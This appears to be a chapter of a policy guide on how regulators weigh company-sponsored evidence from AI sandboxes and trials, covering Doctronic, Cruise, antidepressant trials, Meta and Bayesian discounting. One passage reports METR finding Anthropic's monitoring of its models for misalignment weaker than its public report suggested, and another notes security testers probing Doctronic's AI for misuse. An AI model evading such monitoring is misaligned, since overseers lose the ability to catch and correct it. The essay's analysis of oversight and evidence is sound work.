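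In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is sensible because doctors sometimes disagree. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's new dizzy spells, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

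The licensing board had raised a related concern in April, when it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients might spend months or years on outdated treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and suggested many changes. Their review is a good reason to think the state took safety seriously, but the agreement figures can't show harm that takes years to appear.

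### Safety, security and the latest results

About three months into the pilot under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, state officials published an update. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

At that stage, a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the lack of reported harm is evidence about the AI and the practitioner working together. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, which the state will need to know before the final phase.

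Outside security testers tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. Physicians who review ordinary requests could easily miss these, because few patients try to trick the system. The Utah Office of AI Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that other controls blocked the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs.

The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard favourable comments about the service's languages, round-the-clock hours and convenience. But the pilot was meant to help patients keep taking their medicines, and neither convenience nor agreement with physicians shows whether they did.

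Doctronic reported the latest figures, for January to September 2026, to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them in October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. A high agreement rate among the cases that physicians reviewed doesn't show what happened to the roughly 1,700 requests the AI didn't complete. Some patients may have given up, failed an identity check or needed a doctor, and each reason would mean something different for the service's value.

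The company has also reported no adverse events, but a short run without harm can be luck. Even if all of the nearly 600 completed renewals went well, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 200.

Outside checks have improved since the launch. In March, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello pointed out that no independent evaluation was planned, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one, arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data, and removed one drug from the list. Mello is now one of the state's healthcare AI advisers. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that further pilots announced in October will also have outside evaluators.

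A bill Utah drafted in November would not count checking a sample, or checking after a decision has reached the patient, as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Late checks can't protect the patient whose prescription was wrong, but they can measure how often the AI makes mistakes if someone independent chooses the cases at random and can see each patient's full record.

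### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

Upstart and Doctronic gave regulators figures that needed careful interpretation. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, left out a fact that would have changed the meaning of its account.

Cruise carried passengers in San Francisco under permits from two state regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

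Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended when the taxi first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and concluded in January 2024 that employees had intended to rely on the video to show officials what happened, but internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or in full. The employees did not describe the dragging aloud. The Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to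 federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

A human driver caused the first collision, as Cruise said. But the best evidence of a fault in Cruise's software came afterward, when its car started moving again and dragged the person under it. An official who knew only about the first collision could have blamed the whole crash on bad luck.

The truth came out partly because a street crash leaves evidence with witnesses, police, hospitals and others. A bad loan also leaves a trace when the borrower stops paying. But when hiring software wrongly rejects someone, there may be no record of the mistake outside the company, or even inside it. Four months without a reported problem are therefore weaker evidence in a hiring pilot than in a road test.

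The table compares what the three companies reported with what others found.

| What the company reported | Who produced it | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart: 27% more approvals | Upstart, using its own simulations | Di Maggio and colleagues also found wider access to credit, with a co-author from Upstart |
| Upstart: no disparities needing further analysis | Upstart, comparing its AI with a traditional model | Relman Colfax found lower approval rates for Black applicants and a probable fairer model |
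| Doctronic: 97% agreement with doctors | Doctronic's own physicians | The first physician agreed in 91% of cases; an outside evaluation has begun |
| Cruise: its first account of the crash | Cruise employees | Officials learned that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian |

### What evaluations of sandboxes measure

So far the question has been whether a company's product worked. Governments also want to know whether the sandbox itself was worth running, which requires different measurements.

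The best-known evaluation covers the general financial sandbox that Britain's FCA opened in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) examines whether taking part helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with similar firms that had not, including some that would enter later. This is much better than comparing participants with all other start-ups, because the FCA had chosen the participants for their promise.

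Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50% in relative terms, for example from 10% to 15%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that the sandbox reduced the cost of dealing with regulation and gave investors more information about the firms.

These results are good evidence that the sandbox helped its participants. Capital raised is also harder to inflate than a participant's opinion, since investors risk their own money. But Cornelli and colleagues warn that the results do not show a gain in public welfare. Investors care about profits, and a firm can profit by serving customers well or by taking advantage of them. To tell which, researchers would need to compare outcomes such as prices, losses and complaints for the firm's customers with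 those for similar people who used other firms.

Reports from AI sandboxes are less useful for this purpose because they often describe lessons instead of outcomes. Norway's data protection authority publishes exit reports that explain how privacy law applies to each project. Spain's sandbox for high-risk AI produced guides to complying with the AI Act. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms and published what they learned about testing.

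Such reports can save other companies a lot of work. A company that reads how a hospital tested its chatbot for invented facts can copy the method, and it hardly matters whether the hospital was typical. But counting the reports, or the firms that found them helpful, can't show whether fewer patients received bad advice.

If the official's ministry opened a sandbox for hiring software, it could easily collect figures on how many firms joined, how satisfied they were and how much investment they attracted. Finding out whether applicants were better off would take more effort. The ministry could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applications, including many the software had rejected, without telling them what the software had decided. The recruiters could do the same for applications that employers had screened in the usual way, and the ministry could compare how many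 suitable people each method had turned down.

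## Which results were left out

Regulators can check only the results that someone has shared, and a sponsor may have others. This gap is clearest in drug research, because American drug companies must tell the FDA about every trial they plan to use in an application to sell a drug. They file their methods before the trial and their raw data afterwards, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the results published in medical journals.

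*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) checked whether the trials in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants had been published. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched journals and databases for each trial, then contacted the drug company. If they still found nothing, they sent a certified letter asking whether the results had appeared anywhere, with a deadline for a reply.

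| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher.

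Missing trials caused only part of the 0.10 difference. The FDA's own figures for the published trials average 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for about 0.06. The other 0.04 or so comes from how the articles reported the published trials.

The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so small size doesn't explain why they went unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to believe.

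### Studies, measures and failed cases

The simplest omission is a whole study, as with the 23 unpublished trials. In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance, so the article featured a different one on which it had done better. Nine of the articles left out the planned measure entirely, and two gave it less prominence.

A company testing hiring software might plan to report how many suitable applicants the software rejected, then report complaints instead after seeing that the number looked bad.

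Sponsors and regulators can also leave out failures, such as firms that gave up, customers who dropped out or requests that a product did not complete. Doctronic's product did not complete most of the requests in its pilot. A sandbox report that covers only the products that reached the market has the same gap on a larger scale.

### What changed for newer drugs

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article, which used a different method for patients who had dropped out and reported a positive result.

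Reporting clearly improved. Journals accurately reported 47% of unfavourable trials, up from 11%, and the inflation of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, or from about a third to about a fifth of the true figure. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

Selective publication can be worse for an individual drug than it is on average. The maker of vilazodone ran seven trials. Journals published the two positive ones but not the five negative ones, so a doctor reading them would have seen two successes out of two instead of two out of seven.

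Between the two groups of drugs, journals began to require that trials be registered, and a 2007 American law made companies register trials and report results publicly. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect. Enforcement was weak, and more than $5 billion in fines went uncollected. A public register can still help, because outsiders can see which results are overdue.

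AI policy has no such register, so outsiders usually hear about an unpublished prototype, pilot or internal study from a leak or a lawsuit.

### Meta's halted study of Facebook

In November 2025, court filings from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies became public with fewer passages blacked out. They describe an internal Meta study called Project Mercury. Newsio's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025) reports that Meta started the study in late 2019 to explore how its apps affected political polarisation, well-being and other matters.

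Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal Meta documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to the filings, Meta then stopped further work and attributed the negative findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid.

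The evidence of what the study found is fairly strong, because the school districts' lawyers obtained Meta's own papers through discovery, the process that makes each side in a lawsuit hand over evidence. The motive attributed to Meta for stopping the study is an allegation, and so is the lawsuit's claim, quoted by LegalReader, that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew". The lawyers also chose which passages to quote, so their account is selective.

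Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it has long done research and taken action to protect teenagers, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. The objection about the media is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook makes users unhappy may expect to feel better without it and then say that they do. Drug researchers deal with this by giving some patients a placebo, but that isn't possible here because participants know whether they have quit Facebook.

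However, Meta could have foreseen this problem before the study began. It could also have published the result with a warning, or run a longer study that relied less on self-reports. A regulator should not treat one week of self-reported feelings as proof that Facebook causes depression. But if Meta had sent the regulator only its more favourable studies, the regulator would have needed to know that this one existed.

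### OpenAI's economic research

The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025, WIRED reported, relying partly on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left, one of whom told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

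OpenAI replied that its economists do rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer had told staff that the company should help solve hard problems and not only publish research about them.

The departures and the message are evidence of a real disagreement inside OpenAI, but the broader claim that the company holds back unwelcome findings is an allegation. Outsiders know roughly what Project Mercury did and found. They don't have similar details about OpenAI, so they can't tell whether the company suppressed a result or just chose to study something else, as any employer may. An official who receives an OpenAI study of AI and jobs could reasonably ask which related projects the company started but did not publish.

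### When a reviewer sees more than the public

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its AI poses. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of one such report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The internal version included some examples that the public version left out. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

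A careful reader of the public report could not have corrected for this, since the problem was not in anything Anthropic published. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

### Who can read an EU exit report

Exit reports from the EU's AI sandboxes should in principle prevent many omissions, because the authority writes them and not the company. But the company has a good deal of control over who reads them. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024:

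- The company receives the report and can use it to help show that its product complies with the law. Bodies that check compliance must take the report "positively into account".
- The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, may read it if the company agrees, subject to confidentiality rules.
- The public may read it only if the company and the national authority both explicitly agree.

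The Digital Omnibus has since amended Article 57, so an official should confirm these terms in the current consolidated text. The Commission's implementing rules can add procedural detail, but they rank below the Act and can't remove a company's right to refuse.

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) likewise expect companies to use exit reports as evidence in later audits. Companies therefore have reason to share good reports and keep bad ones private.

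Suppose 20 firms leave a sandbox, of which 12 succeeded and eight failed. If ten of the successful firms but only two of the others agree to publish their reports, the public will see ten successes in 12 reports, or 83%, when the true rate is 60%. This gap appears even if nobody lies and the authority writes every report fairly.

Other documents provide some of the missing information. National authorities must report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, and publish the report or a summary of it. They must also tell the Commission's AI Office when they suspend a test, and the AI Office publishes a list of sandboxes. But the published summary need not include how many firms failed, and the list does not include the firms in each sandbox. An official in a national ministry may be able to ask the authority for these details directly.

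An authority could reduce the problem by asking firms to agree to publication when they join, before anyone knows the result. A firm that refused at that stage would reveal much less about its product than one that refused after seeing its report.

### Why a sandbox needs its failures

Failed tests can be the most useful results from a sandbox. If a hiring firm finds that its human reviewers approve nearly everything the software suggests, other firms can learn that putting a person in charge is not enough. The FDA's failed pilot for medical software was useful because the agency published its reasons for ending it, so other regulators can now avoid vague assessment criteria.

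CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from the University of Florence, collects the views of regulators, academics and others on the EU's sandboxes. Several contributors argued that a sandbox that reports only successes is failing, because unsuccessful tests often reveal more about whether safeguards work. The note advises authorities to actively look for failures and to treat a lack of them as a sign of under-reporting.

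If each of 20 firms in a regulatory sandbox had a one in five chance of failing, independently of the others, all 20 would succeed only about 1% of the time. A report of 20 successes out of 20 would therefore suggest that the authority had admitted only very safe projects, set the tests too low or left out some results. A perfect record would be less surprising with three firms, which would all succeed about half the time.

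CybeRights Center recommends that every exit report cover the legal questions tested, the evidence, the safeguards, the failures, the unresolved issues and any guidance other firms could use. With this standard form, a reader can spot an empty section. The note reports expert opinion and does not measure how often sandboxes hide failures, which nobody seems to know. One contributor also objected to treating sandboxes as experiments, since most have no research question or hypothesis. If so, it is even harder to tell what is missing, because nobody wrote down what the sandbox was meant to find out.

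### Counting what is missing

An official can often find omissions without any access to secret documents. The method resembles the search for missing antidepressant trials:

1. List every firm that the organisers admitted. Press releases, lists of participants and old copies of web pages are good places to look.
2. List every measure that the organisers promised. These may appear in the application, the testing plan, the consent form or the announcement.
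3. List every report due, with its date.
4. Look for each item in the published results. Mark it as reported, changed, missing or not yet due.
5. Ask the sponsor and the regulator about every gap, give them a deadline, and record their answers.

In the third step, it would be unfair to count final results from the FCA's second AI group as missing before 31 December 2026, because its 21 organisations have access until then. The number of organisations is still worth recording now, in case later accounts include only the firms that did well.

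The second report on the official's desk makes a good test. Suppose the software company's original plan named eight employers that would use the product, five measures, four monthly reports and a final one. The official compares the plan with what arrived:

| Item | Promised | Received | Missing | What the gap could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 8 | 6 | 2 | Employers that stopped using the software because it rejected good applicants |
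| Measures | 5 | 2 | 3 | Wrong rejections, differences between groups, decisions that staff reversed |
| Reports | 5 | 1 | 4 | A bad month that the average conceals |

The last column lists unconfirmed possibilities. One employer may have gone out of business, and the company may have given the monthly reports to the regulator but not to the ministry, so the official has to ask. A prompt answer with the missing figures would settle the matter. If the company refuses, how much that should lower the official's confidence depends on how often sponsors with good results also refuse.

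The official can still use the number of firms that took part to limit the possible results. In the earlier example, the public saw 12 exit reports, ten of them favourable, which is a success rate of 83%. If the official knew that 20 firms had taken part, the true rate could be anywhere from 50%, if all eight missing firms had failed, to 90%, if all eight had succeeded. That range is wide, but unlike the 83% figure, it accounts for the missing firms.

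For the first report, the official should ask whether the AI companies tested other versions of the draft rule. If they tried a milder version and the volunteers coped well, that result would be more useful to the ministry than another finding that the strict version is unworkable. The official should also ask whether the consultancy began with more than twelve firms and whether it measured anything besides staff hours.

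This check works only for experiments that had some public record before the results came in. It would not have found Project Mercury, which Meta had never announced. Sponsors can fix this by preregistering their experiments. If a sponsor has not done so, the official can ask it to state in writing that it has disclosed every related study. A false statement would carry some risk for the sponsor, particularly if misleading a regulator is punishable by law.

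### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some results private. If a bank's supplier published exactly which frauds its software misses, it would help criminals. An exit report may also describe training data or methods that took a firm years to develop, and a rival could copy them if the report were published.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It also thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

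Requiring firms to publish every result could also keep some of them out of sandboxes. Drug companies can't sell a new drug in the United States without submitting trial results to the FDA, but AI firms can usually skip the sandbox and launch anyway. A start-up might fear that investors would read about a failed test and leave. The firms with the most doubtful products would have the most to fear, so the published results could be complete but still suffer from selection bias, because the firms that took part would be unusually safe.

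Nobody knows how strongly exposure would deter firms from joining sandboxes. A policy note from CybeRights Center raises the concern that the burdens of taking part, including exposure, put firms off, but it also says there is little solid research on what firms gain. Free advice and protection from fines may be enough for firms to accept a good deal of publicity. Regulators should therefore not accept a threat to stay away as proof that secrecy is necessary.

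A sandbox can protect secrets without hiding results. The note suggests giving regulators the full technical documents in confidence and publishing a separate, substantive version that includes how the firm found and reduced risks. Trusted intermediaries could examine sensitive material under non-disclosure agreements. Contributors accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but did not accept that confidentiality should prevent scrutiny of systems that affect people's basic rights.

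A later METR project shows how far such a compromise can go. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

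Disclosing that evidence was left out is much better than omitting it silently, because readers then know that a large part is missing and roughly what it concerns. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. An evaluator's word may be enough for a general warning about risk, but a ministry about to waive a rule for hiring software has a stronger case for seeing the evidence, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary.

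The number of firms that started, the number that finished and the measures they agreed to report rarely need protection, because they reveal nothing about anyone's code. But if only three firms in a sandbox make hiring software, even an anonymous account of a failure may identify the firm. The authority could wait a year before publishing the account, or combine it with cases from other countries' sandboxes, and in the meantime state that one case is missing.

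## How to calculate a discount for sponsorship

An official who has found gaps in a company's report still has to decide how much to believe the rest. Rejecting the report would waste evidence, and accepting it with a vague warning would leave colleagues to guess how serious the warning is. Calculating a discount still involves guesswork, but it puts a number on each guess so that colleagues or the company can dispute it.

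### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It combines the prior probability, which is how likely the claim seemed before the evidence, with the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

Take the claim that a company's hiring software rejects fewer suitable applicants than human recruiters do. The official thinks it is as likely to be true as false. A test of such claims gives a favourable result 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Now imagine 200 claims like this one, half of them true:

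1. Of the 100 true claims, 80 get a favourable result.
2. Of the 100 false claims, 20 get a favourable result.
3. That makes 100 favourable results, 80 of them for true claims, so a favourable result raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Even chances are odds of 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The rule is:

*odds afterwards* = *odds before* × *likelihood ratio*

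The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An unfavourable result has a ratio of 20 to 80, or 1/4, and lowers the probability to 20%. A more sceptical official who began at 20% would use the same ratio of 4 after a favourable result and end at 50%.

### Reporting the best of three tests

Suppose the company can run three independent tests of this kind and report only the best result. The official receives one favourable report, which looks exactly like the one above, but it is weaker evidence:

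1. If the claim is true, each test has a 0.2 chance of an unfavourable result. All three are unfavourable with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the company has a favourable result to report with probability 0.992.
2. If the claim is false, all three are unfavourable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the company has a favourable result to report with probability 0.488.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.992 divided by 0.488, or about 2.03.
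4. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.03 to 1, which is about 67%.

The reported test may have been flawless. It is worth less because a false claim had three chances to pass instead of one.

An unfavourable report from the same company is much stronger evidence than usual, because it means all three tests failed. The ratio is 0.008 to 0.512, or 1 to 64, and the probability falls to about 1.5%.

| Tests the company could choose from | Ratio for a favourable report | Probability afterwards | Ratio for an unfavourable report | Probability afterwards |
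|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 73% | 1/16 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.03 | 67% | 1/64 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 60% | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 53% | About 1 in a million | Almost 0% |

A company can also get several chances from one trial by measuring more than one outcome or analysing the data in more than one way. These chances aren't independent, because they come from the same participants. If three analyses always gave the same answer, choosing the best would make no difference, and the ratios would stay at 4 and 1/4. In most real cases, the ratios are between those values and the ones in the table.

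The official would learn far more from all three results. Three favourable results have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives a probability of 98%. Two favourable results and one unfavourable give 80%, while one favourable and two unfavourable give 20%. A company that ran three tests and reported only its one success would appear to support a claim that the three results together had made less likely.

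Sometimes the official can't find out how many tests there were. If one and three seem equally likely, the official should average the chances of a favourable report, which gives 0.896 for a true claim and 0.344 for a false one. The ratio is then 2.6 and the probability is 72%.

### Findings against the sponsor's interest

The same asymmetry appears whenever a sponsor's methods favour one answer. In the earlier example, a sponsor's experiments found a rule unworkable 90% of the time when it was unworkable and 60% of the time when it was fine, so that finding was weak evidence. Finding the rule workable would be stronger evidence, because the experiments would do so 40% of the time when it was fine and only 10% of the time when it was unworkable. That is a ratio of 4 in the rule's favour, so the official could be 80% confident that the rule was fine.

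The ratio of 1/64 is an extreme case, because a company with three failures might publish nothing. The unfavourable reports that do appear may come mostly from companies that ran one test and had promised to publish it, and the ratio for those reports is the ordinary 1/4.

Some findings only seem to go against the sponsor's interest. A company may admit a small fault to make a larger claim more believable. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy a certain car. The advice is honest, but it also makes other customers trust him more, so they will pay more. If the second report on the official's desk admitted that the software struggles with scanned CVs, the official should believe that, but the admission would be little evidence that the software is safe in other ways.

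A sponsor may also gain from a rule that burdens it, if the rule hurts its rivals more. Paperwork that costs £200,000 a year takes up 0.01% of revenue for a company with £2 billion in sales and 10% for one with £2 million. If the larger company reports that the rule is workable, the official should not assume that it is speaking against its own interest.

Finally, participants have interests too. Most of those in Open Loop's British programme relied on foundation models, so they could benefit if the CMA was tougher on companies like Meta. This gave them a reason to ask for stronger enforcement, even though Meta probably didn't push them to.

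### What silence means

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

The argument works in steps. Suppose every company that leaves a sandbox gets a score from 1 to 5, that all scores are equally common, and that companies may keep theirs private:

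1. If nobody published, the official would assume that each company had the average score of 3. Companies with a 4 or 5 would therefore publish.
2. The silent companies would then have scores from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish.
3. The average among the rest would fall to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish.
4. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and the official would know it.

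This works only under several conditions, which is why regulators still need disclosure rules. The most important condition is that the official knows there is something to disclose. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment. An official can detect it for an EU exit report, but not for an unannounced study like Project Mercury.

Suppose a company would publish only a favourable result, and the official thinks there is a 60% chance that it ran the 80/20 test described above. The chance that the company publishes nothing is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 if its claim is true and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 if the claim is false, so its silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 37%. If the official knew that the company had run the test, the probability would fall to 20%. A public list of tests would therefore make a company's silence more informative, even if the list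 contained no results.

Companies may also have legitimate reasons to withhold figures, such as protecting trade secrets. If companies with good figures refuse to share them 30% of the time and companies with bad figures refuse 90% of the time, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers the probability of good figures from 50% to 25%. But if companies with good figures refuse 80% of the time, a refusal lowers that probability only to 47%.

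A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains. For example, its hiring software might reject very few suitable people but let through many unsuitable ones. The company might expect one official to care about applicants and another about employers, and decide that saying nothing is safer.

Even when the conditions hold, people often fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin ran laboratory experiments in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The other player earned more for accurate guesses, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone should reveal their number except those with the lowest possible one. They report in a VoxEU article that players with low numbers often stayed silent and the guessers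 were not suspicious enough. The guesses improved when the researchers told players how often people with each number had stayed silent. A regulator could do something similar by publishing how many firms with good and bad results had agreed to release their exit reports.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he presented. If a company presents case studies of three employers out of eight, and the weakest of the three shows a 5% improvement, the official should assume that the other five improved by 5% at most.

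### Tests designed to persuade

A company can gain from its choice of test even if it publishes everything and the official knows exactly what the company is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

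The same numbers fit a request for a waiver. Of 100 products, 30 are safe, and the official grants a waiver if a product is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the official refuses them all. With a perfect test, 30 get waivers. The company does best with a test that every safe product passes and that three in seven unsafe products also pass:

1. All 30 safe products pass.
2. Of the 70 unsafe products, 30 also pass and 40 fail.
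3. Of the 60 products that pass, half are safe, so the official grants 60 waivers.

This test benefits the companies but not the official. Refusing all 100 products would have been the right decision for the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, the official correctly refuses 40 products and correctly approves 30, which is again 70 right decisions out of 100.

A company is unlikely to know an official's standard this precisely, but it can still make a test easy enough that many unsafe products pass. In this example, a little independent evidence helps a lot, because a product that passes the company's test is 50% likely to be safe and only just meets the official's standard. If the official then ran an independent 80/20 test, that probability would rise to 80% if the product passed or fall to 20% if it failed, giving the official a good reason to approve or refuse it.

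A sponsor doesn't always want a weak test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician, who chooses how far a policy should go, not just yes or no. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if the policy they want depends mostly on the facts, and with no study if it depends mostly on a fixed preference. A slanted study doesn't help the lobbyist in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that when industries do benefit from slanted studies, the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the sponsor's goals may differ from those in the model. A waiver that the official either grants or refuses is closer to the prosecutor's case.

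### When selection helps the regulator

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, examine a researcher who uses some advance knowledge of where a treatment will work to get a good result. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper with the same main title, turned a simple version of this problem into a laboratory game.

There are two sites, and at each one the treatment either works (an effect of 1) or doesn't (an effect of 0), with equal chances. The researcher can test only one site, and a researcher who knows nothing about either picks at random. The expected average effect across both sites is then 3/4 after a good result and 1/4 after a bad one, because the untested site is still equally likely to have either effect.

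Now let the researcher learn the effect at the first site before choosing. If the treatment works there, the researcher tests that site, and if not, the researcher tests the second. There are four equally likely cases:

| First site | Second site | Site tested | Result | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | First | Good | 1 |
| Works | Fails | First | Good | 1/2 |
| Fails | Works | Second | Good | 1/2 |
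| Fails | Fails | Second | Bad | 0 |

Three in four results are now good, up from one in two, but each good result is weaker evidence, because the average effect given a good result is 2/3. A bad result means the treatment failed at both sites.

Whether selecting the site hurts the regulator depends on how large an average effect it requires. A regulator that requires 0.2 would approve after either result from a random site, because the expected effect is 0.25 even after a bad result. If the researcher selects the site, this regulator can correctly reject a treatment that works nowhere. A regulator that requires 0.7 would approve after a good result from a random site, but would reject every treatment tested at a selected one, so the researcher loses too. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that in such cases both sides would benefit from strict procedures that stop the researcher from selecting.

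When Degan and colleagues had people play this game, the players acting as researchers mostly chose sites as the theory predicted, but the evaluators' decisions differed significantly from the predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to select sites, even where fully rational evaluators would have made them worse off. Selection hurt the evaluators when they needed strong evidence to approve. An official considering a waiver that could harm applicants is in a similar position and should not count on correcting for selection by instinct.

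Selection can also help when the result is a measurement instead of a pass or fail. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who takes several measurements and reports the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the evaluator knows how many measurements there were, the highest is more informative than a single random one, but it is less informative if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

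The highest of several normally distributed measurements tends to fall within a fairly narrow range. If an accuracy test has normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three results is about 8.5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. An official who subtracts 8.5 gets a more precise figure than a single honest test would have given. If the errors were exponential with the same standard deviation, the best of three would have a standard deviation of nearly 12.

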